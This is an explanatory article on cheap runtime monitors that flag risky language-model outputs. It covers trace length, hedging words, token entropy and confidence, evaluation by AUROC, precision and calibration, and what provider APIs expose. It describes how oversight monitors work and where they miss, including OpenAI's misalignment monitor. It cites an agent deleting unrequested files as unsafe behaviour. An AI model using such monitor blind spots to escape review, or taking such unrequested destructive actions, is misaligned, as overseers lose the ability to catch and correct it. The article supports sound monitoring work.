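# Length, hedging and entropy as runtime risk monitors for language models

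## What are output-based risk monitors, and how are they judged?

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a sampling rule picks one. Reasoning models also write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Several statistics of this process take almost no extra computation to measure: how long the trace is, how often it contains a hedge (a word or phrase that expresses doubt, such as "maybe" or "probably"), how often it repeats itself, and how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens.

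Length, hedging and entropy are surface features, meaning they are computed from the text or its token probabilities without using the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. An output-based risk monitor uses surface features to estimate, while the model is in use, whether an output is bad. "Bad" can mean a wrong answer or unsafe behaviour, such as an agent deleting files that nobody asked it to delete.

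Output-based risk monitoring grew out of research on model confidence. For older neural networks, researchers used methods such as deep ensembles, in which several separately trained networks answer the same question and disagreement among them serves as a warning. *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, a survey from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, concludes that those methods are insufficient on their own for language models. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had language models estimate the probability that their own answers were true. A year later, Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which is calculated by sampling several answers, grouping the ones that mean the same thing, and measuring how widely the samples spread over the groups. They tested it on OPT, a family of models that did not write long reasoning traces. Studies of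 trace length and of hedging inside traces followed in 2025.

### From score to action

A runtime monitor is a procedure that scores a model's output during or just after generation and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. It has three parts:

1. **Score.** The monitor turns the output into a number, for example the count of tokens in the trace.
2. **Threshold.** The operator picks a cut-off, usually by looking at scores on a sample of past outputs.
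3. **Action.** When the score passes the cut-off, the system blocks the output, escalates it to a stronger model or a costlier check, resamples (has the model try again), or sends the case to a human.

*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) presents a complete monitor of this kind. Its score combines a hedging ratio with verbalized confidence, the confidence level a model states when asked. The hedging ratio is the number of hedges in the trace divided by one plus the number of phrases that signal checking, such as "let me check". The monitor standardizes both measures, using means and standard deviations from 90 sample traces per model, and then subtracts the ratio from the confidence. A high score suggests a correct answer. By default, the system accepts answers that score zero or above and defers the rest. If traces without hedges were common enough in the sample, the system accepts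 answers from such traces without calculating a score.

Across seven models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, this procedure accepted 71% of answers, and 89.7% of those were correct. Pandey and colleagues report a gain of 9.2 percentage points, which implies that accuracy without any monitor was about 80%. But the system deferred the other 29% of questions, which a person or another system then has to handle.

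When a monitor acts matters as much as the score it gives. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reviews the reasoning and actions of the company's newest agents as they work, without holding up each step. It can stop a conversation, but an action may already have finished by then, and stopping does not undo it. Whether it can stop a conversation also depends on how the customer connects. Some requests carry enough context for the system to recognise a continuing conversation and block it. Others only produce an alert, and this monitor does not cover requests through the older Chat Completions interface. OpenAI treats a flag as a reason for review rather than proof of misbehaviour, and warns that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work.

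Other products supply only part of the chain, or run the check earlier. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that in June 2026 the company began returning moderation scores for prompts and outputs alongside the generated text. Developers still have to set the threshold and choose the action. In October the company added an option in which a model approves or denies an agent's requests to use tools, so the check happens before the agent acts. The customer pays for the extra tokens this uses.

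### Signals and the access they need

DNV sorts methods by how much of the model the user can see. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, grey-box methods also use probabilities or similar by-products, and white-box methods need access to the model itself. These categories don't determine how much computation a method needs, as the table shows.

| Signal | What the monitor must see | Cost beyond one normal answer |
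|---|---|---|
| Trace length | A token count | Almost none |
| Hedges, repetition | The text | Almost none |
| Verbalized confidence | The text, plus an added line in the prompt | A few tokens |
| Log-probability, token entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Agreement between samples | Several answers to the same prompt | About ten times the generation, at ten samples |
| Verdict of a second model | The text | At least one more model call |
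| Probe on activations | The model's internals | Little, once someone has trained the probe |

Log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token it produced. Token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability across the possible tokens at that position. Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

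Repeated sampling works with any model that accepts a prompt, but it takes a lot of computation for reasoning models, where a single pass can run to thousands of tokens. A probe adds little computation because it uses numbers the model has already computed, but only the provider or someone who runs the model on their own machines can install one.

### What the main providers expose in late 2026

Most organisations use the strongest models through an API, which lets their software send a prompt and receive an answer. The provider therefore decides which surface features a customer can compute.

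OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning trace, but its guide to reasoning models says that developers can request a summary and that every response reports the exact number of reasoning tokens. Access to token probabilities is more limited. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none", while GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not. If the log-probability rule also applies to the 6.2 models, customers can get token probabilities from some of the cheaper models with reasoning switched off, but not from the flagship.

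Even when an API offers log-probabilities, it may offer only some of them. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) used models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, whose APIs then returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. Toney-Wails and Wails assigned all the remaining probability to a single "other" token. This makes the computed entropy slightly too low, since the true distribution spreads that remainder over many tokens.

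Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also withholds the raw trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer receives either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. Recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, leave the field empty unless the developer requests the summary. Prompting for the trace may not work either, because several of these models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer. Anthropic still bills for the full trace, so the output-token count includes the hidden part. Anthropic also offers a layer that lets developers call Claude with OpenAI's software, but according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for token log probabilities and always leaves the matching response field empty.

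Google offers optional summaries of its Gemini models' raw thoughts, and Google Cloud's documentation shows a separate count of thinking tokens in the usage data. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give the most access. OpenAI's open-weight models write their raw trace to a separate "analysis" channel, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, and anyone running an open-weight model can also read its token probabilities and activations.

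Length is therefore the one feature of the hidden trace that customers of all three companies can still measure or closely estimate. They can count hedges only in the summary, whose wording differs from the trace's. Pandey and colleagues had full traces from four models and summaries from three. They found no hedges in 17.7% of the full traces and 35.4% of the summaries, and they attribute the difference to compression, which drops expressions of doubt. The comparison is loose because the two groups contain different models. The summaries also varied greatly between models. More than half of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast contained no hedge, compared with 0.9% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An operator who sets a hedging threshold on one provider's summaries cannot assume it will work on another's.

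Providers can monitor more than their customers can. OpenAI's misalignment monitor reviews its models' reasoning, which the API does not return to anyone outside the company.

### Error rates and AUROC

To judge a monitor, an evaluator runs it on outputs whose quality is already known and counts four kinds of case. True positives (TP) are bad outputs that the monitor flags, and false negatives (FN) are bad outputs that it misses. False positives (FP) are good outputs that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are good outputs that it lets through. Three ratios follow:

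- The **true-positive rate** is the share of bad outputs that the monitor flags: $\mathrm{TPR} = TP/(TP+FN)$.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of good outputs that it flags: $\mathrm{FPR} = FP/(FP+TN)$.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged outputs that really are bad: $TP/(TP+FP)$.

All three depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad outputs but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad output a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

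Researchers like AUROC because it needs no choice of threshold, which makes it easy to compare monitors even when their scores are on different scales. In a comparison by Pandey and colleagues, their own method did best, with a mean AUROC of 0.79 over 21 combinations of model and benchmark. Trace length alone reached 0.70.

### Why a good AUROC can mean mostly false alarms

Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 1% are bad. That makes 1,000 bad answers and 99,000 good ones. A monitor catches 60% of the bad answers at a false-positive rate of 5%. It then raises 600 true alarms and 4,950 false ones, and its precision is

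$$\frac{600}{600 + 4{,}950} \approx 11\%.$$

Roughly eight of every nine alarms are false, although a false-positive rate of 5% sounds low. The 5% applies to a group 99 times as large as the group the monitor is looking for. In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate, the share of all outputs that are bad, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

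AUROC does not depend on $\pi$, because it compares a random bad output with a random good one, however rare either kind is in use. With the same monitor and the same two error rates, precision rises to 75% if 20% of answers are bad and falls to about 1% if one answer in a thousand is bad, while AUROC stays the same in all three cases. The 20% case is close to the test conditions of Pandey and colleagues, whose models got about a fifth of the questions wrong. Benchmark questions are deliberately hard, so a monitor that looks precise on them can raise mostly false alarms on everyday traffic.

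AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on at most 5% of good answers cares only about the leftmost 5% of the ROC plot. The example monitor gives one point on the curve, and the area under a curve through that point can be anywhere from 0.57 (if the monitor ranks the other answers as badly as possible) to 0.98 (if it ranks them as well as possible). Joining the point to the curve's two endpoints with straight lines gives an area of 0.775, which is nearly as high as the best mean in the *SELFDOUBT* comparison, even though the monitor's precision at that point is 11%.

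Whether 11% precision is good enough depends on what happens to flagged answers. If a person checks each one for five minutes, finding the 600 bad ones takes about 460 hours. If the model instead regenerates each flagged answer, the false alarms add about 5% to the amount of text generated, which many operators would accept. The monitor is also useful as a filter. A flagged answer is about eleven times as likely to be bad as an answer picked at random, and 0.42% of the answers it lets through are bad, compared with 1% of all answers.

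For half of the alarms to be true in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6% with no loss of true positives. The usual benchmarks are too small to confirm such a rate. Pandey and colleagues used three, with between 198 and 300 questions from each. If a model answers 240 of 300 questions correctly, only those 240 answers can be used to measure false alarms, and 0.6% of 240 is between one and two.

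A better guide for many uses is to report coverage, the share of answers the system accepts, together with the accuracy of the accepted answers. Pandey and colleagues also summarise this trade-off over all thresholds in a figure they call AURAC, and the choice of measure changes their result. On AUROC their method beats semantic entropy by 0.049, a statistically significant margin. On AURAC the two are level, at 0.8992 and 0.8988. (Their method still needs only a tenth of the generation.)

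### Calibration and distribution shift

Some monitors output a probability, for example a 90% chance that the answer is correct. Such a monitor is well calibrated if, as DNV puts it in plain terms, answers given with 90% confidence turn out correct 90% of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between stated or predicted confidence and actual accuracy. The usual way to compute it is to sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

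$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ the total.

A monitor can be well calibrated without ranking answers well, and the reverse. In the example above, a monitor that gives every answer a 99% chance of being correct has a calibration error of zero, because 99% of the answers are correct. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives every answer the same score. Halving all of a well-calibrated monitor's scores would ruin its calibration without changing its ranking or AUROC. Poor calibration is tolerable in a system that only needs to pick the worst 5% of its answers for review, but a doctor who reads "90% sure" on a screen needs that figure to be accurate.

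All of these figures describe the data on which the evaluator measured them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a monitor and the data it is used on, such as new subjects, new users or a new version of the model. It can make a threshold unsuitable without changing how the monitor ranks answers. If an operator moves a monitor that flags long traces to tasks that need longer traces for good and bad answers alike, its AUROC may not change, yet it could now flag half of the good answers because the operator chose the cut-off on shorter traces. Pandey and colleagues took their 90 calibration traces per model from the same benchmarks on which they tested the method, so their accuracy and coverage figures apply to operators whose traffic resembles the calibration sample. Other operators would need to set the threshold again on their own data.

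## Are longer answers more often wrong?

On most benchmarks, a reasoning model's wrong answers tend to have longer traces than its right ones. Length alone often ranks answers about as well as the model's stated confidence. Much of this happens because hard questions produce both long traces and errors. It is less clear whether a long answer is more likely to be wrong than a short answer to the same question. An operator who flags risky answers can use length in either case, but one who picks the best of several attempts at a question can use it only if it predicts errors among answers to that question.

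### How well length predicts errors

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. All six descend from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, so they could be compared with Qwen2.5 versions that had no reasoning training. The test used 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. These cover medical exams, science, general knowledge and trivia, and include Folktexts, which describes a person from US census data and asks whether their income is above a threshold.

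The models answered every question under three prompts. One required confidence as a phrase such as "highly likely", one as a number from 0 to 100, and one as a number for each of the model's five best guesses. The table gives the mean AUROC over the ten datasets and three prompts, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Verbalized confidence | Trace length | Both, added |
|---|---|---|---|
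| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.685 | 0.601 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT-32B | 0.725 | 0.732 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.614 | 0.566 | 0.622 |
| Nemotron-7B | 0.654 | 0.669 | 0.695 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 0.607 | 0.622 | 0.649 |

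In all six reasoning models, length scores within 0.03 of verbalized confidence on average, but the gaps are larger on some individual datasets. On Folktexts, Skywork-OR1's numerical confidence scored 0.728 and length scored 0.564. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, length scored 0.810 for iw-SFT and the model's confidence phrases scored 0.717.

For the last column, Devic and colleagues rescaled both measures to mean 0 and variance 1 across a dataset and added them, counting shorter traces as more confident. For the four 32B models, this sum was the best of the three scores in 110 of 120 cases (four models, ten datasets, three prompts). Most of the exceptions were on Folktexts and NonambigQA, a set of short factual questions. The gain over the better single measure is about 0.03. One likely reason is that stated confidence is coarse. Skywork-OR1 gave only multiples of five, mostly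 85 and 95, so length can separate answers with the same stated confidence.

Calculating the sum requires a batch of earlier outputs for the rescaling, but doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Length alone doesn't need a special prompt either. When Devic and colleagues removed the request for a confidence level from the prompt, the average AUROC for length changed by no more than 0.005 in the three 32B models they compared.

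An AUROC near 0.75 still leaves many short wrong answers and long right ones. *U-Space* (2026) pooled answers from three models and found that the length distributions of correct and incorrect answers overlap substantially. It concluded that length is useful in aggregate but not enough to judge a single answer. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the pooled distribution also had a second peak because the models differ in their usual answer length. An operator who runs several models therefore needs a separate length threshold for each.

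### Do forking tokens explain it?

Devic and colleagues considered three explanations for the signal: forking tokens, question difficulty and a bias in a common training algorithm. They favour forking tokens, which tend to appear where the model's token entropy is high and the text could have continued differently. To find these tokens, they generated new answers from OpenThinker2, Skywork-OR1 and the plain Qwen2.5 model, and measured entropy over the 30 most probable tokens at each position. For each dataset they kept the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy, excluding any that appeared in fewer than 20 responses. The list for Skywork-OR1 includes "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait", but also "yeah", "outline" and "another".

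Counting these 50 tokens in a trace predicted errors about as well as length did. The averages were 0.738 for the count and 0.728 for length in OpenThinker2, 0.699 and 0.693 in Skywork-OR1, and 0.586 and 0.595 in the plain Qwen2.5 model. For OpenThinker2, the best single token on each dataset (usually "maybe") averaged 0.724, nearly matching length. That figure is inflated because the researchers picked the token for each dataset after seeing which one worked best there.

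The count and the length also rise together. Their median Spearman rank correlation across the ten datasets was well above 0.8 in both reasoning models. Adding the two scores gave 0.739 for OpenThinker2, almost the same as the count alone.

So length and the count of forking tokens carry nearly the same information, but this does not show that length works because of forking tokens. A longer trace contains more of almost every common word. Devic and colleagues also found that the count performed better as they added more tokens to the list, until it matched length. That would also happen if each added word only made the count a less noisy measure of length.

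A better test is length control, which removes the part of a signal that length explains. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, applied it to hedges, which overlap heavily with forking tokens. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the number of hedges had an AUROC of 0.807. Controlling for length reduced it to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Althoubi concludes that hedge counts are a proxy for length.

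That result is evidence against these words carrying a separate signal, at least for one model on one benchmark. It doesn't settle the direction of causation, because neither study varied the number of forking tokens while holding the rest of the trace fixed. Both sets of results fit a simpler explanation in which a model that hasn't settled on an answer tries more alternatives, and each attempt adds length and another "maybe".

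### Is it a side effect of the training algorithm?

Many reasoning models are trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, scores them, and gives each one an advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. Training then makes the tokens of good answers more likely and those of bad answers less likely. The original version of GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its length.

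Dividing by length creates a bias. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 1,000 tokens while the other has 4,000. Each token receives a penalty of 0.001 in the short answer but only 0.00025 in the long one. The formula therefore encourages longer wrong answers and shorter right ones. If this bias were the only cause of the link between length and errors, the link would be an artifact of one formula.

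The four 32B models can't answer the question, because all of them learned from traces written by DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used GRPO, or build on a model that did. They could have inherited the bias. Devic and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems themselves, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by length. These are the AUROCs of trace length before and after about 200 training steps:

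| Dataset | Before | After GRPO | After Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.599 | 0.618 | 0.584 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.506 | 0.492 | 0.534 |
| Folktexts | 0.667 | 0.637 | 0.628 |
| MediQ | 0.568 | 0.587 | 0.587 |
| MedMCQA | 0.552 | 0.599 | 0.565 |
| MMLU | 0.548 | 0.584 | 0.587 |
| MMLU-Pro NoMath | 0.577 | 0.573 | 0.599 |
| NonambigQA | 0.434 | 0.477 | 0.516 |
| SciQ | 0.592 | 0.644 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA | 0.538 | 0.643 | 0.683 |
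| **Average** | **0.558** | **0.585** | **0.591** |

Length improved as a signal at least as much without the biased term as with it, so the bias is not necessary for the signal. The experiment is weaker evidence that reasoning training creates the signal. The average gain under Dr. GRPO is 0.033, and more than two thirds of it comes from TriviaQA and NonambigQA. On the other eight datasets the mean gain is about 0.01, while the sampling error on one dataset of 1,000 questions is close to 0.02. The final average of 0.591 is also far below the 0.67 to 0.75 of the 32B models. A short training run on a small model may be too little to reproduce what those models learned.

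### Hard questions or bad answers?

Question difficulty is the most obvious reason longer answers would more often be wrong. A model writes more on hard questions and also gets them wrong more often, so length would predict errors even if, among answers to the same question, it were unrelated to quality.

This effect can be strong. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions in 1,000 tokens each and gets 95 right, then answers 100 hard ones in 5,000 tokens each and gets 50 right. Length has an AUROC of 0.78 on this set, higher than any average in the first table. But every answer within a group has the same length, so length gives no information about which answers to the hard questions are wrong.

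To control for difficulty, Devic and colleagues ran OpenThinker2 on 10,000 mathematics questions that a language model had sorted into difficulty levels. Correct traces grew steadily longer as difficulty rose. Length also predicted errors better than chance among questions of the same level, including the hardest. The control is only partial, because questions that another model places at the same level can still differ in difficulty for OpenThinker2. The main tests can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, because they compare answers to different questions.

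Sampling many answers to the same question removes the problem. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) took ten samples per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models, R1-Distill and DeepScaleR. The questions came from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems. Across questions, correct and wrong answers differed greatly in length. On MATH, for example, DeepScaleR's correct answers averaged 2,460 tokens and its wrong ones 6,106.

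Difficulty accounts for some of that gap. Su and colleagues took the MATH questions that DeepScaleR got right in all ten attempts and split them by whether R1-Distill also got ten out of ten. DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on the questions that R1-Distill always got right and 2,833 on the harder ones, which R1-Distill got wrong at least once. All of DeepScaleR's answers in this comparison were correct, so errors can't explain the extra length.

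Within a single question the pattern is weaker and changes direction. Su and colleagues ranked the ten samples for each question from shortest to longest and calculated accuracy at each rank:

- For DeepScaleR on MATH, the shortest sample was the most accurate.
- For DeepScaleR on GSM8K and R1-Distill on MATH, the second shortest was.
- For R1-Distill on GSM8K, it was the fourth shortest.

Accuracy fell towards the longest samples in all four cases. So among several answers to one question, a very long one is a poor choice, but the shortest isn't always the best.

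In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found a similar rise and fall in accuracy for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 50 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and sorted the answers to each problem into five bins by length. On several problems accuracy rose with length, peaked and then dropped, and the average over all 30 had the same shape. A smaller follow-up with Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss also found that accuracy was highest within a certain range of lengths.

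In their multiplication test, DeepSeek-R1 was right on numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong on numbers of more than twelve, regardless of the length of its trace. Accuracy rose and then fell with length only between seven and eleven digits. Length can therefore help distinguish right answers from wrong ones only on questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

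Marjanović and colleagues suggest that a very long trace can go wrong in two ways. The model may start on a bad approach and keep trying until it gives up, or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it while checking, and give a different one. They warn that the result isn't an argument against letting models think longer, because a model may still need a long trace for a problem it can't solve in a short one.

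Whether length picks out hard questions or bad attempts matters little if the monitor sends risky answers to a person, since both lead to errors. It matters more if the monitor resamples, because a trace that was long because the question is hard will probably be long again. A threshold based on all traffic then keeps triggering on the same questions without finding a better answer. To choose among samples, a system should compare their lengths with one another, and even then the most it can safely do is avoid the longest.

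### Do cut-off answers explain the pattern?

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may write. A trace that reaches the limit often ends without an answer, so it counts as both long and wrong. Enough of these traces could create the whole correlation between length and error. Su and colleagues stopped answers at about 8,000 tokens, and the wrong MATH answers averaged over 6,000, which suggests that many reached the limit. They list the limit as a possible cause of the drop in accuracy among the longest samples.

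*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared answer length with correctness on six mathematics benchmarks, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens for most models. Answers close to the limit were almost always wrong. But among answers that finished well short of it, longer ones were still more often wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. The effect was stronger in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained only on worked examples. Cut-offs therefore can't fully explain why longer answers are more often wrong, but question difficulty still might, because the study pooled different questions.

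Devic and colleagues used a tight limit of 4,096 tokens in their main tests. When they doubled it to 8,192 for their forking-token runs, the average AUROC of length fell only slightly, from 0.735 to 0.728 for OpenThinker2 and from 0.720 to 0.693 for Skywork-OR1. The comparison is rough because they also sampled more randomly in those runs, but cut-offs probably inflate the signal a little.

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with several methods meant to shorten its reasoning traces. Wrong answers still tended to have longer traces than correct ones on all three datasets.

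### Where length fails

Length predicts errors poorly when a model gets most questions wrong. In the study by Devic and colleagues, the four 32B models answered between 39% and 46% of SuperGPQA's graduate-level questions correctly, and the AUROC of length ranged from 0.55 to 0.64. Verbalized confidence was weak there too. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found no useful length signal on Humanity's Last Exam, where models got very few questions right.

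Guessing seems to be one of two problems at low accuracy. On a multiple-choice question, a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one, so no signal taken from the model's output can separate them. Althoubi estimated that lucky guesses made up 53% of the correct answers that Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, gave to the four-option science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and calculated that this caps the AUROC of any such signal at 0.735.

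The other problem is that traces don't keep getting longer as questions get harder. Su and colleagues found that R1-Distill averaged 7,387 tokens on MATH questions that it always failed but DeepScaleR sometimes solved. On questions that neither model ever solved, it averaged 6,500. The token limit may have distorted these averages, but it can't easily explain why the harder questions got shorter answers.

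Length is also a poor signal when it barely varies. Althoubi tested eight open-weight models on five benchmarks. Length had AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on the three sets of open-ended mathematics problems, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on the two multiple-choice sets. The mean AUROC of 0.70 that Pandey and colleagues found for length, also on multiple-choice questions, is within the multiple-choice range.

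These results conflict with a central claim by Devic and colleagues, that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training. On MATH-500, Althoubi's four models with reasoning switched on or built in averaged 0.872, and the four without averaged 0.878. In two pairs, the same Qwen3 model ran with reasoning on and off, so differences between model families can't explain the result there. The highest single score, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training. Althoubi had predicted the opposite before running the analysis. Althoubi marked answers by exact match, so a grader that makes more mistakes on long answers can't explain the scores.

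Althoubi attributes this to answer format, since open-ended mathematics produces a wide range of lengths in any model and multiple-choice questions do not. The five benchmarks can't fully separate format from subject, because all the open-ended sets are mathematics and neither multiple-choice set is. Format also doesn't fully explain what Devic and colleagues found. TriviaQA and NonambigQA ask for free-form answers, yet length was a much weaker predictor of errors on them before reasoning training than after. With the phrase prompt, length's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.608 for the plain 32B model and between 0.751 and 0.851 for the four reasoning models.

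The two findings are compatible if the usefulness of length depends on how much it varies with difficulty. A model without reasoning training might write two sentences for any trivia question but a page or more for a hard equation, so length is informative only for the equation. After reasoning training, its traces on trivia are also long and varied. On this reading, operators can do a simple first check, without any correct answers, by measuring how widely trace lengths vary on their own traffic. If they hardly vary, length will be of little use. Wide variation doesn't guarantee that length will work, since Althoubi also found that it becomes less accurate on benchmarks other than the one used for fitting.

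### Longer agent runs

An agent works in steps, such as opening a file, editing it or running a test, and the length of a run is the number of steps. Earlier studies of coding agents found that failed runs are longer. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) tested whether this holds after controlling for task difficulty. They analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs to fix in Python projects. Nearly every agent attempted every task, which let the researchers compare the runs in two ways.

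They first compared each agent's failed runs with its successful ones across all tasks. Failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9%. The reported effect sizes correspond to AUROCs from about 0.59 to 0.78, roughly the same range as for trace length in question answering. Every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved.

Mehtiyev and Assunção then compared, for each task, the agents that solved it with those that failed. The result reversed for the 416 tasks with both outcomes. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 263 tasks (63%). They conclude that operators should not use run length alone to detect failure.

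Their numbers don't justify advice that strong. An operator who runs one agent on a mix of tasks is in the first situation, where longer runs failed more often. The reversal shows that a length alarm mostly picks out hard tasks, which may still be worth a person's attention. Length is a much worse reason to stop a run early, because the agents that solved a given task usually took more steps than the agents that failed.

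The second comparison has its own confounder, because it is between different agents. If better agents read more code and run more tests, they will take longer and succeed more often, even if an unusually long run is a bad sign for any one agent. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task, so they could not check whether an agent's longer runs fail more often. That would require the same agent to attempt the same task many times, an experiment that Su and colleagues ran for mathematics but that is missing here.

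They recommend watching an agent's first ten steps instead. Across the 19 agents, those that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68), and those that spent more of these ten steps on edits solved fewer (−0.78). But each agent followed much the same pattern on easy and hard tasks. The correlations therefore help to identify good agents, but no one has tested whether they can be used to predict which of one agent's runs will fail. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line agents, also notes that most research of this kind uses code-repository tasks rather than general terminal work.

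## Do hedging and other wording cues mark wrong answers?

Hedges in a reasoning trace are a weak to moderate sign of a wrong answer, depending on how the monitor counts them. Hedges in the final answer are a weak sign, and most wrong answers contain none. Operators can often check only the final answer, because the main commercial providers withhold the raw trace.

### How often a trace hedges

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models whose full traces they could read. They used 4,428 competition mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard benchmark that covers many subjects. For each trace they calculated a hedging rate, the share of sentences that contain at least one expression from a fixed list. Traces with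 higher hedging rates more often led to wrong answers, but the correlations are small:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Correlation of hedging rate with accuracy | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | 72.5% | −0.24 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Omni-MATH | 69.1% | −0.14 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1, HLE | 8.6% | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, HLE | 9.2% | −0.04 | 0.54 |

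The last column is a rough conversion that assumes hedging rates follow bell curves of equal width among right and wrong answers. The conversion helps because a correlation can't get very large when almost every answer is wrong. DeepSeek-R1's hedging on HLE ranks answers about as well as Claude's on Omni-MATH, even though its correlation is weaker. Claude's correlation on HLE is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

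The word list may account for some of the weakness. Besides "might" and "perhaps", it includes "should", "rather", "usually" and "mainly", which often express no doubt. Part of the correlation within each benchmark may also come from its harder questions, since the median trace hedged in about 10% of its sentences on Omni-MATH and 20% on HLE.

On Omni-MATH, accuracy fell by 6.2% for each additional 1,000 words in DeepSeek-R1's traces and by 3% in Claude's. On HLE, accuracy showed no pattern with length, whereas DeepSeek-R1's hedging rate was still slightly informative. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also had another model rate the emotional tone of each trace. Accuracy on Omni-MATH was highest when the tone stayed level or became slightly more positive, but tone was uninformative on HLE.

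### Which words go with errors

Some individual words marked wrong answers better than the overall hedging rate did. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues took every word that appeared in at least 300 traces from each model on each benchmark, and divided the accuracy of the traces containing it by the model's average accuracy on that benchmark. A ratio of 0.5 means answers were right half as often as usual when the word appeared.

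| Word | DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | Claude, Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1, HLE | Claude, HLE | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| complexity | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| guess | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| stuck | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| hard | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| probably | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

When DeepSeek-R1 used the word "guess" on Omni-MATH, it was right about 30% of the time, compared with 72.5% overall. The HLE figures for these words are much less certain, with margins of error between 0.22 and 0.32, because the models got so few of those questions right.

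No word was a comparable sign of a right answer. Only "so" was associated with higher accuracy in all four cases, and the researchers attribute that to chance.

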